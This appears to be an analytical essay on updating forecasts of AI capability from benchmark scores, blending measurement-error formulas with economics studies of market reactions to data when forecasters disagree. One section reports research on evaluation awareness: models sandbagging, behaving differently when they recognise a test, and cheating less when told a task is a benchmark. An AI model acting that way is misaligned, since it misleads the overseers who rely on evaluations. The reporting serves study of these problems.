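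That range describes success on problems like those in Tier 4, not how far the model's ability extends beyond them. A much better mathematician could solve at most one more Tier 4 problem. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave AI models 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). A new model could solve many more of those problems and score barely higher on Tier 4, so an observer should treat a score near the ceiling as a lower limit on ability.

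Errors in a benchmark's problems can limit how high models score, however capable they are. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* cites an original estimate that 7% of FrontierMath problems had errors. In June 2026 Epoch released a revision that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the revision raised scores but left the models' rankings broadly similar. Someone who compared a new score with a forecast made for the old version could therefore mistake the effect of the corrections for an improvement in AI capabilities.

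FrontierMath also allows a partial check for leaked answers, because OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, can see only some of the problems. Before the revision, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, and Epoch withheld the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. If leaked answers had inflated the score, the model should have done better on the problems OpenAI could see. But the 30-point gap was not statistically significant, so a check on so few problems could easily miss a modest advantage from leaks.

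### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it does in ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such evaluations check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, not how much it can do, but test recognition could also distort capability scores. O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model could deliberately underperform to seem less dangerous, which researchers call sandbagging.

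How often a model recognises a test doesn't determine how much to correct its score, or even in which direction. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this complaint about Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, but gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour had changed.

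OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen measured such a change by comparing how well six models respected warnings in a test and in roughly similar cases from real use, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being in a test in 57–84% of the test cases and 5–24% of the real ones. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, whereas the usual fear is that models do better when tested. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning itself for a trick.

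A smaller experiment found a large effect in the other direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports what happened when Claude Fable 5.2 was told that a task designed to tempt it into cheating was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from a single environment, but it suggests that a correction that works for one model may not work for its successor.

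### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim to

A perfectly repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing. Messing's method estimates how much a score would vary with different questions or graders, but Messing notes that checking whether the test covers the intended ability takes outside evidence. The most direct evidence comes from comparing test results with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. Their test was badly wrong about how often models respect warnings, but OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. The test was therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often any of them would misbehave.

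Agreement between different tests is weaker evidence. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, are closely correlated with scores on coding and machine learning benchmarks. These tests may all partly measure one general ability, in which case a high score on any of them deserves some weight. But companies that tune their models for one popular test probably tune them for others too, which could also make scores rise together.

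When testers rebuild a benchmark, they can see how much of a score depended on the original material. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a version without historical vulnerabilities. The drop may be due partly to memorised answers and partly to harder tasks. Either way, an observer interested in attacks on unfamiliar software should give more weight to the 39%.

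Problems of this kind are hard to express as a margin of error. If a test omits an important part of AI research, a more precise score won't show whether AI can do that part. The observer should account for the omission when judging the likelihood ratio for the target question, rather than widen the score's margin by a few points.

### Correcting the score and estimating the noise

Random error could have pushed the score either way, so the observer should allow for it by lowering the update weight, which is the share of a surprise that they pass on to their estimate of the underlying quantity. A known bias has a direction, so the observer should correct the score for it before deciding how much weight to give it. If leaked answers raised a score above the forecast, but the corrected score would be below it, an observer who only gave the inflated score less weight would still raise their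 estimate when they should lower it.

The forecasts may already allow for the bias. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey expected a high score on SWE-bench Verified partly because companies optimise their models for it. The observer should correct both the result and the forecasts or neither, because correcting only the result would make it look too low compared with the forecasts.

The following checklist gives a rough estimate of the noise. Suppose a company reports 80% on a 500-task benchmark for which the median forecast was 70%, and the forecasters did not account for the possibility of leaked answers.

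1. **Calculate the sampling error.** The formula gives 1.8 points. For scores near 0% or 100%, use a Wilson interval instead.
2. **Allow for related tasks.** If the tester doesn't publish an adjusted error, multiply by a plausible factor. Miller's examples range from 1.1 to 3. A factor of 1.5 gives 2.7 points here.
3. **Compare different graders, settings and testers.** Suppose the same model's scores vary between them with a standard deviation of 2 points, beyond what sampling error explains.
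4. **Correct for known bias, and keep the uncertainty about the correction.** If leaked answers probably added 4 points, with a standard error of 2, the corrected score is 76%.
5. **Combine the errors.** If they are independent, square them, add them and take the square root: √(2.7² + 2² + 2²) = 3.9 points.
6. **Check for a ceiling or a limit on effort.** If either held the score down, treat it as a lower limit on the model's ability.

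The surprise is now 6 points instead of 10, with a standard error of 3.9 instead of 1.8. If the panel's forecasts ranged from 40% to 95%, most of that disagreement would have to come from something other than noise in the test, such as different views about how fast AI is improving.

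## Calculating how far to move

Once the observer has a surprise, corrected for known bias, and an estimate of the noise, the share of the surprise to pass on depends on how unsure the observer was beforehand. Let V be the variance of the observer's uncertainty about the underlying quantity, meaning the score the model would average on a very large and clean version of the test. Let N be the variance of the noise. Then:

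update weight = V/(V + N)

new estimate = old estimate + update weight × surprise

### Where the formula comes from

Suppose the old estimate was too low by an amount a, and noise then added an amount e to the published score. The surprise is a + e, but the observer sees only the sum. If the observer passes on a share w of it, the new estimate is still wrong by a − w(a + e), which is (1 − w)a − we. When a and e are independent, the average squared error is:

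(1 − w)²V + w²N

Increasing w removes more of the old error but lets in more of the noise. The total error is smallest when (1 − w)V = wN, which gives w = V/(V + N). If the uncertainty and the noise both follow bell curves, Bayes' rule gives the same answer, and the variance after the update is VN/(V + N).

| V | N | Update weight | Move after a 10-point surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 points |
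| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 8 points |
| 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 2 points |
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 5 points |

Forecaster disagreement has no fixed effect on the update, because the weight on the result depends only on the ratio of V to N. If a divided panel is a reason to be less sure how capable the model is, V rises and the observer should move further. If it is a reason to think the test is noisy, N rises and the observer should move less. If it raises both by the same factor, the weight doesn't change.

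The earlier checklist ended with a surprise of 6 points and noise with a standard deviation of 3.9, so N is about 15. If an observer's prior uncertainty had a standard deviation of 10 points, V is 100, the weight is 0.87, and the observer moves 5.2 points. If the standard deviation was 4 points, the weight is 0.52 and the observer moves 3.1 points.

Copying V from a forecast of the score overstates it, because a published score contains noise and a careful forecaster's range for it has a variance of V + N. If that range has a standard deviation of 8 points, its variance is 64, so V is 64 − 15 = 49 and the weight is 0.77. Using 64 as V would count the noise twice and give a weight of 0.81.

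After each result, the remaining variance becomes the new V. With V and N both at 1, the first result gets a weight of 0.5, the second a third and the third a quarter. These weights are correct only if the underlying quantity doesn't change. If new models add 1 to the observer's variance between results, the weight instead settles at about 0.62. Both calculations also require the noise in each result to be independent. Five scores from one benchmark with leaked answers all contain the same error, so averaging them won't remove it.

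### A panel with two camps

The formula can fail badly when forecasts fall into separate clusters. In the divided panel described earlier, two forecasters expected a score of 30%, one expected 50% and two expected 70%, each with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. Suppose the score is 62% and N is 15. Treating the panel as one wide bell curve gives a V of about 325 and a weight of 0.96, which moves the estimate from 50% to 61.5%.

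Applying Bayes' rule to each camp gives a different answer. A score of 62% is 8 points below the optimists' forecast, 12 above the middle forecast and 32 above the pessimists' forecast. An observer who trusted all five forecasters equally beforehand should now put 93% of the probability on the optimists' view and nearly all the rest on the middle one. The new estimate is 67%, which is higher than the score because, if the optimists' narrow range is right, 62% is probably an unlucky result for a model whose underlying score is near 68%.

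That conclusion depends on trusting the forecasters' narrow ranges. If they are overconfident, the camps' ranges should be wider and overlap more, which moves the answer back towards the simple formula. But when forecasts are clustered, an observer should at least do the calculation separately for each camp before relying on a single weight.

### A model in which disagreement is noise

In Born and colleagues' model of share prices, disagreement always lowers the update weight. Company profits depend on technology, the model's term for the economy's underlying potential. Technology changes each period by a random amount with variance V. Nobody can observe this change directly, and traders see only an economic indicator equal to the change plus noise. The average and variance of the noise differ from period to period, for example because temporary events distort a particular statistic.

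Each period has three steps:

1. Traders learn what the level of technology was in the previous period. Each of them also privately sees one random draw from the current distribution of noise. They have no reason to expect technology to rise rather than fall, so each trader's forecast of the indicator is simply that draw.
2. A media company publishes all the forecasts. The model has infinitely many traders, so the average forecast exactly equals the average noise, and the variance of the forecasts exactly equals N. Everyone now expects the same figure. Share prices don't move, because the survey contains no information about technology.
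3. The indicator comes out. Traders multiply the surprise by V/(V + N) to revise their estimate of technology, and share prices move in proportion.

If V is 4, traders pass on 80% of the surprise when the forecasts have a variance of 1, and 20% when the variance is 16. Born and colleagues cite American labour statistics as a real example of a weak link between an indicator and the economy. In the years up to 2014, the statistics improved partly because discouraged people stopped looking for work. Forecasts of new claims for unemployment benefit were unusually scattered in early 2014.

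The result depends on the first step's assumption that traders' private information concerns only the noise. Traders all share the same view of the technology, so they can disagree only about the noise. A similar assumption is reasonable for an AI benchmark if forecasters agree on how capable the next model will be but disagree about how many tasks are broken, how much computing power the testers will allow, or whether leaked answers will raise the score.

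The assumption fails when forecasters disagree about how capable the next model will be or how fast AI is improving, because their spread then belongs in V. The second step is also unrealistic for AI, because reading one another's forecasts doesn't reliably lead people to agree, as the 2023 adversarial collaboration found.

Researchers could check which case applies by asking each forecaster to predict both the score the company will publish and the score the same model would get on a repaired, private version of the test. The disagreement is about noise if the forecasts differ for the published score but agree for the repaired test, and about ability if they differ just as much for both.

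### Splitting disagreement between the two terms

Most panels probably disagree about both. Suppose V and N are the observer's estimates before allowing for disagreement, D is the variance of the panel's forecasts, and s is the share of D that concerns ability. An observer who trusts the forecasters equally, and thinks they have not already allowed for one another's views, can add each part of D to the matching term:

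update weight = (V + sD)/(V + N + D)

Take a V of 36, an N of 15 and forecasts with a standard deviation of 10 points, so that D is 100.

| Share of disagreement about ability | Update weight | Move after a 10-point surprise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 2.4 points |
| Half | 0.57 | 5.7 points |
| All | 0.90 | 9.0 points |

Without disagreement, the weight would be 36/51, or 0.71. Disagreement pulls the weight towards s, the share of the disagreement that is about ability, so it raises the weight only if s is above 0.71. In general, a divided panel is a reason to update more when s is larger than the weight the observer would otherwise have used. An observer who already planned to move their estimate by most of a surprise will therefore usually have to lower the weight, unless the disagreement is almost entirely about ability.

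### When disagreement makes the consensus a worse guide

In Born and colleagues' model, traders can trust the average forecast completely because the survey reveals the average noise exactly. *Bond Yield Responses to Macro News* (Hördahl, Kısacıkoğlu and Xia, 2026) drops that assumption. Investors in its model want to predict interest rates, which depend on the state of the economy and on how strongly the central bank reacts to it. Forecasters have private information about the economy itself, and their disagreement affects how far investors should trust the consensus.

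Each forecast equals the true state of the economy plus two errors. One is a bias that affects everyone who uses the same forecasting model, and the other is personal to the forecaster. If λ is the share of disagreement that comes from differences between forecasting models, and J is the number of forecasters, then:

variance of the consensus's error = ωλD + (1 − λ)D/J

When J is large, personal errors mostly cancel, but the forecasting models' biases don't, because each additional person who uses a model brings the same bias. The factor ω converts the differences between models into an error in the average. For example, ω would be 1 if the panel divided evenly between two models with independent biases.

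If a panel of 50 gives forecasts with a standard deviation of 10 points, D is 100. With no shared errors, λ is 0 and the consensus has an error variance of 100/50 = 2, or a standard deviation of 1.4 points. If λ is 0.4, the value Hördahl and colleagues use in their simulation, and ω is 1, the variance is 40 + 1.2 = 41.2, or a standard deviation of 6.4 points. The forecasters disagree equally in both cases, but the consensus is on average more than four times as far from the truth in the second.

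Expanding the panel to 500 people would reduce the error only from 6.4 points to 6.3. Adding new ways of thinking would help much more. If the same 50 people used five equally popular models with independent biases instead of two, ω would fall to 0.25 and the error to 3.3 points. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) concludes more generally that dependent sources are worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that the limit on this number is often remarkably low. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of 0.4, a panel of 50 is worth about 2.4 independent forecasters, and no larger panel can be worth more than 2.5.

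### Errors that disagreement can't reveal

In Hördahl and colleagues' formula, the error of the consensus is zero when D is zero, which implies that a unanimous panel must be right. That can't hold for AI forecasters who agree because they have all extended the same trend line.

Barron, Kim and colleagues (1998), in *Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment*, avoid the problem in a model of analysts forecasting company earnings. Like Lahiri and Sheng, they separate the errors that all forecasters share, which add nothing to disagreement, from those peculiar to each forecaster:

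variance of the consensus's error = C + D/J

Here C is the variance of the shared error. An observer can estimate it by averaging the squared errors of the panel's past consensus forecasts and subtracting D/J. The current forecasts alone aren't enough to estimate it.

The AI Digest survey missed by 20 points, 7 points and less than 1 point on three benchmarks, so its average squared miss was about 150. Even if individual forecasts had a standard deviation of 20 points, averaging 400 of them would leave a variance of only 1. Almost all of the 150 must therefore have come from errors respondents shared or from noise in the tests. An observer with no other information might put the standard deviation of the consensus's error at up to 12 points, though three benchmarks are far too few for a reliable estimate.

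Earlier forecasts of AI benchmarks also contained a large shared error. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, where the results fell in the far right tail of their predicted ranges. Averaging the two groups' forecasts would not have removed the error, because both were too low.

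Barron and colleagues also show that disagreement can rise while the consensus improves. Suppose 50 forecasters have read only the same public report and all give the same forecast, whose error has a standard deviation of 10 points. Each then receives an independent private clue as precise as the report, perhaps from trying an unreleased model, and gives the two sources equal weight. Their forecasts now differ with a standard deviation of 5 points, but the standard deviation of their average's error has halved to about 5. In Hördahl and colleagues' formula, with the other terms fixed, more disagreement always means a worse consensus. Their formula suits a panel divided between rival theories better than one whose members have each learned something new.

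### Measured surprise and true surprise

If the consensus is an imperfect guide, the true surprise is the distance between the score and the best estimate an observer could have made from everything known beforehand, including the consensus. Hördahl and colleagues call this the structural surprise, and they call the distance between the score and the consensus the measured surprise.

Suppose an observer's own estimate is 60%, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the panel's consensus is 70%, with an error of 6.4 points. The observer can treat the consensus as a noisy signal and weight the two estimates by the inverse of their variances. The consensus then gets a weight of 64/(64 + 41.2), or 0.61, so the observer's best estimate before seeing the evaluation result is 66.1%, with a variance of about 25.

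The published score is then 68%. The measured surprise is minus 2 points, so someone who looked only at the consensus would call the score disappointing, but the true surprise is plus 1.9 points. With an N of 15, the update weight is 25/(25 + 15), or 0.63, and the observer should move up to 67.3%. An observer with no view of their own would adopt the consensus. The measured and true surprises would then be the same, and V would be the variance of the consensus's error.

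The consensus can also be out of date. Rigobon and Sack (2008), in *Noisy Macroeconomic Announcements, Monetary Policy, and Asset Prices*, looked at the 78 forecasts Bloomberg had collected for an American employment report in November 2004. Forecasters had submitted 13 of them more than two weeks in advance and most of the others about a week in advance. AI forecasts are often months old when a score arrives, and companies may have released several stronger models in the meantime. An observer who measures the surprise from the old consensus would count those releases as news a second time.

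Rigobon and Sack distinguish errors in measuring expectations from noise in the data. If a survey misstates what investors expected, investors still react fully to the real news, but economists who rely on the survey see only part of that reaction. Investors have good reason to react less when the data themselves are noisy. Only noise in the data is a reason to lower the update weight, while a bad consensus calls for a better starting estimate.

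When Rigobon and Sack corrected for both problems, the estimated reactions of asset prices often doubled or tripled. Some of the correction must have been too large, because it implied that 94% of the measured surprise in a manufacturing index was noise, which they doubted. They suspected that markets were also reacting to other figures released at the same time. The same can happen when a company publishes twenty benchmark scores at once and an observer attributes everyone's reaction to one of them.

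### When dampening prevails

In Hördahl and colleagues' model, a worse consensus leaves investors more uncertain before the result, so they give the true surprise more weight. But it also makes the measured surprise a poorer substitute for the true one, so the reaction looks weaker when measured from the consensus. In the following figures, only the quality of the consensus changes. The observer's own standard deviation stays at 8 points and N at 15.

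| Standard deviation of the consensus's error | Weight on the true surprise | Average reaction per point of measured surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 points | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 5.6 points | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| 6.4 points | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 10 points | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| 20 points | 0.79 | 0.13 |

The weight on the true surprise rises all the way down the table, while the reaction to the measured surprise rises and then falls. Leaving aside what investors learn about the central bank, Hördahl and colleagues prove that it peaks when:

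variance of the consensus's error = standard deviation of the noise × standard deviation of the prior uncertainty

The prior uncertainty is the observer's uncertainty before seeing the consensus. In the example, the peak is at 3.9 × 8 = 31, or a consensus error of 5.6 points. Above the peak, the dampening effect is stronger, so more disagreement weakens the reaction to the measured surprise. If the test were noisier, with a noise standard deviation of 12 points, the peak would be at 96, or a consensus error of 9.8 points. The panel of 50 with a consensus error of 6.4 points would then be below the peak, and more disagreement would strengthen the reaction.

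Dampening therefore prevails in this model when the test is precise compared with the consensus. In Born and colleagues' model, the reaction weakens because the indicator is noisy. Both models can produce the same pattern in market prices, but they have opposite implications for an observer. The observer should give the score less weight if scattered forecasts are a sign of noise, but should shift weight from the consensus to the score if they are a sign of a poor consensus.

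In Hördahl and colleagues' model, whether disagreement dampens reactions depends on how noisy the announcements are. They simulated it with announcement noise that had a standard deviation of 0.10, which puts the economy beyond the peak, where disagreement dampens reactions. They note that 0.50 would have produced the opposite result. They argue that economic releases are usually precise compared with the spread of forecasts, and the market data they studied are mostly consistent with this. A benchmark with thousands of sound tasks may resemble those releases, but one with 50 tasks and many faulty answers may not.

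### Learning which theory is right

Investors in the same model also learn about the central bank. It follows either a policy that reacts strongly to the economy or one that reacts weakly, and economic figures tend to be higher under the strong policy. A high figure is therefore evidence for the strong policy as well as for a strong economy. When two theories predict different scores with the same variance, the evidence is:

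change in log-odds = (gap between the two predictions ÷ variance of the score) × surprise

The surprise here is the distance from the midpoint between the predictions, and the logarithms are natural ones.

Suppose one theory is that AI progress is accelerating and another is that it is steady, and the accelerating theory predicts a score 10 points higher. Before the release, the observer in the earlier example had a variance of 25 for the underlying score and 15 for noise, for a total of 40. A score 8 points above the midpoint between the two predictions adds (10 ÷ 40) × 8 = 2 to the log-odds of acceleration. This is a likelihood ratio of about 7.4, which would raise someone's probability of acceleration from 50% to 88%.

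If the consensus had been worthless, the observer's uncertainty would have stayed at 64, and the total variance would have been 79. The same surprise would have had a likelihood ratio of only 2.75 and moved the observer from 50% to 73%. The update weight for the model's ability would have been 0.81 instead of 0.63. A poor consensus makes a result more informative about the model but less informative about the theory, because when nobody knew beforehand how capable the model would be, a high score could easily come from an unusually good model in a period of steady progress.

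This effect strengthens the dampening in the simulation. When disagreement rises from its 5th to its 95th percentile, bond yields react 46% less, while the mismeasured surprise alone reduces the reaction by 28%. Hördahl and colleagues attribute the rest to weaker learning about the central bank's policy.

By contrast, uncertainty about which theory is right increases the reaction. In the bond model, investors revise their interest rate forecasts the most when they consider the two policies equally likely.

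### Choosing which term to change

The update weight determines how far the observer revises their estimate of what the test measures. To then update on the target question, the observer needs a likelihood ratio or conditional forecasts written down in advance. Disagreement can affect either step, and the observer should change only the term it affects. If the source of the disagreement is unknown, the observer can calculate the update under each plausible source and report the range. In the earlier example, a 10-point surprise justified an update of anywhere from 2.4 to 9 points, depending on why the forecasters disagreed, so finding out the reason would have helped more than measuring the score more precisely.

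| What the forecasters disagree about | Term to change | What the observer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty tasks, leaked answers, graders or testing budgets | N | Correct for any known bias, then raise N and move less |
| How capable the model is, or how fast AI is improving | V | Raise V and move further |
| Nothing but the forecast itself, because some used old information or a biased forecasting model | Error of the consensus | Give the consensus less weight, recalculate the starting estimate and measure the surprise from there |
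| Theories of progress that predict different scores | Log-odds of the theories | Shift towards the theory that predicted the score better |
| Theories of progress that predict the same score for now | None | Update the estimate of ability and keep both theories |
| What the score shows about the target question | Likelihood ratio for the target question | Update the estimate of ability as usual, and average the probabilities that each reading gives the score |
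| How capable AI would affect the world | Conditional forecasts for the target question | Update the estimate of ability as usual, and keep a wide range for the effects |

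## How markets respond to economic data when forecasters disagree

Government agencies and survey firms publish figures on jobs, prices and growth at fixed times, dozens of analysts forecast each one, and financial markets react within minutes. In theory, disagreement among forecasters can either raise or lower the weight an observer should give a result. In four studies, share prices, bond yields and exchange rates generally moved less after a surprise if the forecasts had been widely scattered. Economists disagree about why, and the effect varies a great deal between indicators and over time.

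### Measuring the reaction

Economists measure these reactions with an event study, which compares the price of an asset just before a figure comes out with its price shortly afterwards. If only a few minutes separate the two prices, little else is likely to have happened, so the figure probably caused most of the change. A regression over many releases then estimates what makes the reaction stronger or weaker:

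price change = a + b × surprise + c × surprise × disagreement + d × surprise × uncertainty + other terms

The surprise is measured in units of its typical size. Disagreement is the standard deviation of the forecasts, and in the regression both disagreement and uncertainty are expressed as standard deviations from their own averages. So b is the reaction to a typical surprise when disagreement and uncertainty are average. That reaction changes by c when disagreement is one standard deviation higher, and by d when uncertainty is one standard deviation higher. If c has the opposite sign to b, disagreement weakens the reaction.

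Born and colleagues applied this method to 1,671 releases of six American indicators between 1997 and 2015. An average of 51 analysts gave Bloomberg, a financial data company, a forecast for each release, which they could revise until the night before. Born and colleagues measured the change in the price of futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from five minutes before each release to five minutes after. Futures trade early in the morning, when most of these figures come out and the New York Stock Exchange is still closed. The researchers measured uncertainty with a separate index of how hard the real economy is to predict.

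The estimates below are percentage changes in the futures price. Payrolls are the monthly change in the number of jobs outside farming, and "n.s." marks an estimate that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Indicator | Reaction to a typical surprise (b) | Effect of more disagreement (c) | Effect of more uncertainty (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payrolls | 0.265 | −0.082 | +0.136 |
| New claims for unemployment benefit | −0.056 | +0.012 | −0.026 |
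| Manufacturing survey | 0.129 | −0.016 (n.s.) | +0.015 (n.s.) |
| Consumer confidence | 0.168 | −0.034 | +0.052 |
| GDP growth | 0.119 | −0.046 (n.s.) | +0.075 |
| Consumer prices | −0.095 | +0.049 | −0.049 |

Share prices fall when benefit claims or consumer prices are higher than expected, so b is negative for those two indicators. For all six indicators, disagreement weakens the reaction and uncertainty strengthens it. The difference between the two effects is statistically clear for every indicator except the manufacturing survey.

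Born and colleagues' coefficients imply that one extra standard deviation of forecaster disagreement reduces the market reaction to payrolls by 31%, from 0.265 to 0.183. The paper says the reaction halves, but that would take about 1.6 standard deviations. The reduction is 52% for consumer prices, where "halved" is accurate, and between 12% and 39% for the other four indicators.

These reductions assume that uncertainty stays the same, which it often doesn't. In monthly averages across the six indicators, disagreement and uncertainty had a correlation of about 0.5. If payrolls follow that pattern, then when disagreement is one standard deviation above average, uncertainty is typically half a standard deviation above average. The expected reaction is then 0.265 − 0.082 + 0.5 × 0.136 = 0.251, or 5% below normal. The two effects almost cancel, so scattered forecasts alone give little reason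 to expect a weak reaction.

The type of uncertainty also matters. When Born and colleagues replaced their index with a measure of uncertainty about monetary policy, share prices reacted less to economic news when uncertainty was higher. Good news may then make investors fear higher interest rates, which reduce the value of future profits and offset some of the gain in share prices.

Currencies and European bonds show a similar pattern. In *Forecaster heterogeneity, surprises and financial markets*, Pericoli and Veronese (2015) studied the dollar-euro exchange rate and long-term interest rates in the United States and Germany from 1999 to 2014. Surprises in American economic data moved all of them more when forecasters had agreed more closely. The result held for the main indicators, in both daily and intraday data, although the strength of the reactions changed over the period.

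### Treasury yields before and after the pandemic

A bond's yield is the return an investor earns by buying it at today's price. Yields on US government bonds, called Treasuries, usually rise after strong economic data because investors expect the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to set higher interest rates. Hördahl and colleagues studied how yields changed from five minutes before a data release to 15 minutes after. They covered six indicators from 1998 to 2024, leaving out March to June 2020, when the pandemic disrupted markets and produced extreme surprises. They measured uncertainty about future interest rates from the prices of options and futures.

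Before 2020, disagreement weakened the reaction of yields to all six indicators, most clearly for payrolls. Uncertainty about interest rates strengthened their reaction to every indicator except consumer prices. Uncertainty about monetary policy had the opposite effect on share prices, perhaps because yields depend directly on what the central bank will do, while good economic news can affect shares in two opposing ways.

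After the pandemic, the effect of forecaster disagreement on how yields reacted to payroll surprises almost disappeared. The table shows the change in yields, in percentage points, after a surprise of one standard deviation.

| Treasury bond | Reaction before 2020 | Effect of more disagreement before 2020 | Reaction from July 2020 | Effect of more disagreement from July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
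| 2-year | 0.246 | −0.176 | 0.191 | −0.034 |
| 5-year | 0.290 | −0.260 | 0.205 | −0.026 |
| 10-year | 0.219 | −0.220 | 0.150 | −0.016 |

The effect of disagreement shrank by a factor of 5 to 14, depending on the bond. (Hördahl and colleagues mention a fifty-fold drop, but their coefficients don't support it.) These figures are better for comparing the two periods than for comparing bonds with shares, because Born and colleagues calculated their standard deviations from different years.

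Hördahl and colleagues think one reason is that the payroll data became noisier. About 60% of employers in the government's sample answered the survey before the pandemic, and fewer than 45% did afterwards. In August 2024, a preliminary revision removed about 818,000 jobs from the official count for the year to March, the largest downward revision of its kind since 2009. The average reaction of yields to payrolls also fell by between 22% and 32%, which is what we would expect if investors trusted the figures less. If investors already know that a figure is unreliable, disagreement among forecasters may give them little further reason to discount it.

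After inflation surged in 2021, data on consumer prices also became more useful for predicting what the Federal Reserve would do. Uncertainty about interest rates began to strengthen the market reaction to consumer prices, and disagreement weakened that reaction more than ten times as much as before. The later estimates are much less certain because there were only 375 observations after the pandemic, compared with about 2,500 before it.

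Hördahl and colleagues tested whether slow changes in the economy could have produced these patterns by coincidence. They shuffled each indicator's surprises among its release dates 1,000 times and reran the regression each time. If the real estimates were no more extreme than the shuffled ones, the patterns would have little to do with what was announced.

The evidence that investors react more to data in uncertain times is broader than the evidence that they react less when forecasters disagree. Six indicators, three bonds and two periods give 36 estimates for uncertainty and 36 for disagreement. In each set, about two should be significant at the usual 5% level by chance. For uncertainty, 14 were, but for disagreement only four were: payrolls before 2020 for all three bonds, and consumer prices after the pandemic for the 10-year bond. All 18 estimates for disagreement before 2020 pointed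 towards a weaker reaction, but only the three for payrolls were statistically significant.

### Who is on the panel

*Forecast Dispersion and the Price Impact of Macroeconomic News* (Badidi, 2026) covers the largest set of indicators, with 25 types of announcement between 1997 and 2021, including the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, and an average of 62 forecasters for each. It uses price changes over the whole day, which include reactions to other news. On average, one extra standard deviation of disagreement reduced the reaction of shares and Treasury bonds by about 15% to 20%.

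Badidi's explanation depends on the forecasters' experience. In her model, everyone starts from the same public information, and each forecaster adds private information. Newcomers have poor private information, so they sensibly stay close to the public view. A panel of newcomers can therefore agree closely while knowing very little, and investors then learn a lot from the release. If veterans agree, it is because each has good private information. Investors can learn most of what they need from that consensus, so the release moves prices less.

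In the model, disagreement weakens the reaction when most of the panel is inexperienced and strengthens it when most of the panel is experienced. Badidi counted forecasters as experienced if they had forecast every release of the same indicator over the previous year, or as many as anyone had. An extra standard deviation of disagreement reduced the reaction of share prices by about a quarter when nobody on the panel was experienced, and increased it by about a quarter when everybody was. The effects on longer-term Treasury bonds were in the same directions but smaller. Disagreement switched from weakening the reaction to strengthening it when about 60% of the panel was experienced. The average panel was 39% experienced, which would explain why disagreement usually weakens the reaction.

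Other evidence supports the assumption that experienced forecasters know more. They were more accurate for most indicators and relied less on late information. An analyst who had forecast all 12 payroll releases in the previous year submitted a forecast 1.2 days earlier, on average, than one who had forecast none. Trading volumes and prices also moved more in the days before a release when an experienced panel agreed, as expected if investors were already acting on the consensus.

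Inexperienced forecasters tend to drop out in uncertain times, so a panel's experience might reflect how uncertain the economy is. To reduce this problem, Badidi predicted each panel's experience from its experience a year earlier, which should have little to do with current uncertainty, and the result held. But the regression estimates one average reaction for all 25 announcements, so the result could still partly reflect other differences between indicators that attract loyal forecasters and those that don't.

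Payrolls fit the explanation poorly. About 55% of payroll forecasters are experienced, close to the 60% threshold at which disagreement should have no effect. Yet the other studies find some of the clearest weakening for payrolls, and Badidi also estimates that disagreement reduces the reaction of two-year yields to payrolls by over 14%. The 60% figure is an average across indicators, so the threshold for payrolls may be higher.

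Experienced forecasters can also share a mistake. Macrosynergy's *When economic data surprises matter most* quotes Pericoli and Veronese's finding that more than a quarter of payroll figures fell outside the range of forecasts, compared with fewer than 5% of first estimates of GDP growth. In Born and colleagues' data, about 70 people forecast each payroll figure. If the outcome behaved like one more forecast from the same group, it would be the highest or lowest of 71 numbers 2/71 of the time, or about 3%.

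Pericoli and Veronese, like Zarnowitz and Lambros, suspect that forecasters stay near the consensus to avoid standing out. Some of the gap would exist anyway, because good forecasts leave out whatever nobody can predict and so vary less than the outcomes do. Whatever the cause, the range of payroll forecasts badly understates how surprising the actual figure can be.

### Investors who read the same news differently

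A price is a kind of average, so it can stay the same while investors change their minds in opposite directions. All these explanations instead treat a weak reaction as a sign that investors learned little from the release.

Kandel and Pearson (1995), in *Differential Interpretation of Public Signals and Trade in Speculative Markets*, argued that investors often interpret the same announcement differently. If they all interpreted it the same way, the price could adjust with little trading, but neither the pattern of trading and price changes around announcements nor analysts' revisions to their earnings forecasts fit that assumption.

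Minute-by-minute data also suggest that investors interpret the same news differently. *Volume, Volatility, and Public News Announcements* (Bollerslev, Li and Xue, 2018) found that trading surged around Federal Reserve meetings even without a large jump in prices. Around announcements in general, trading volume was less closely tied to the size of price movements when professional forecasters disagreed more.

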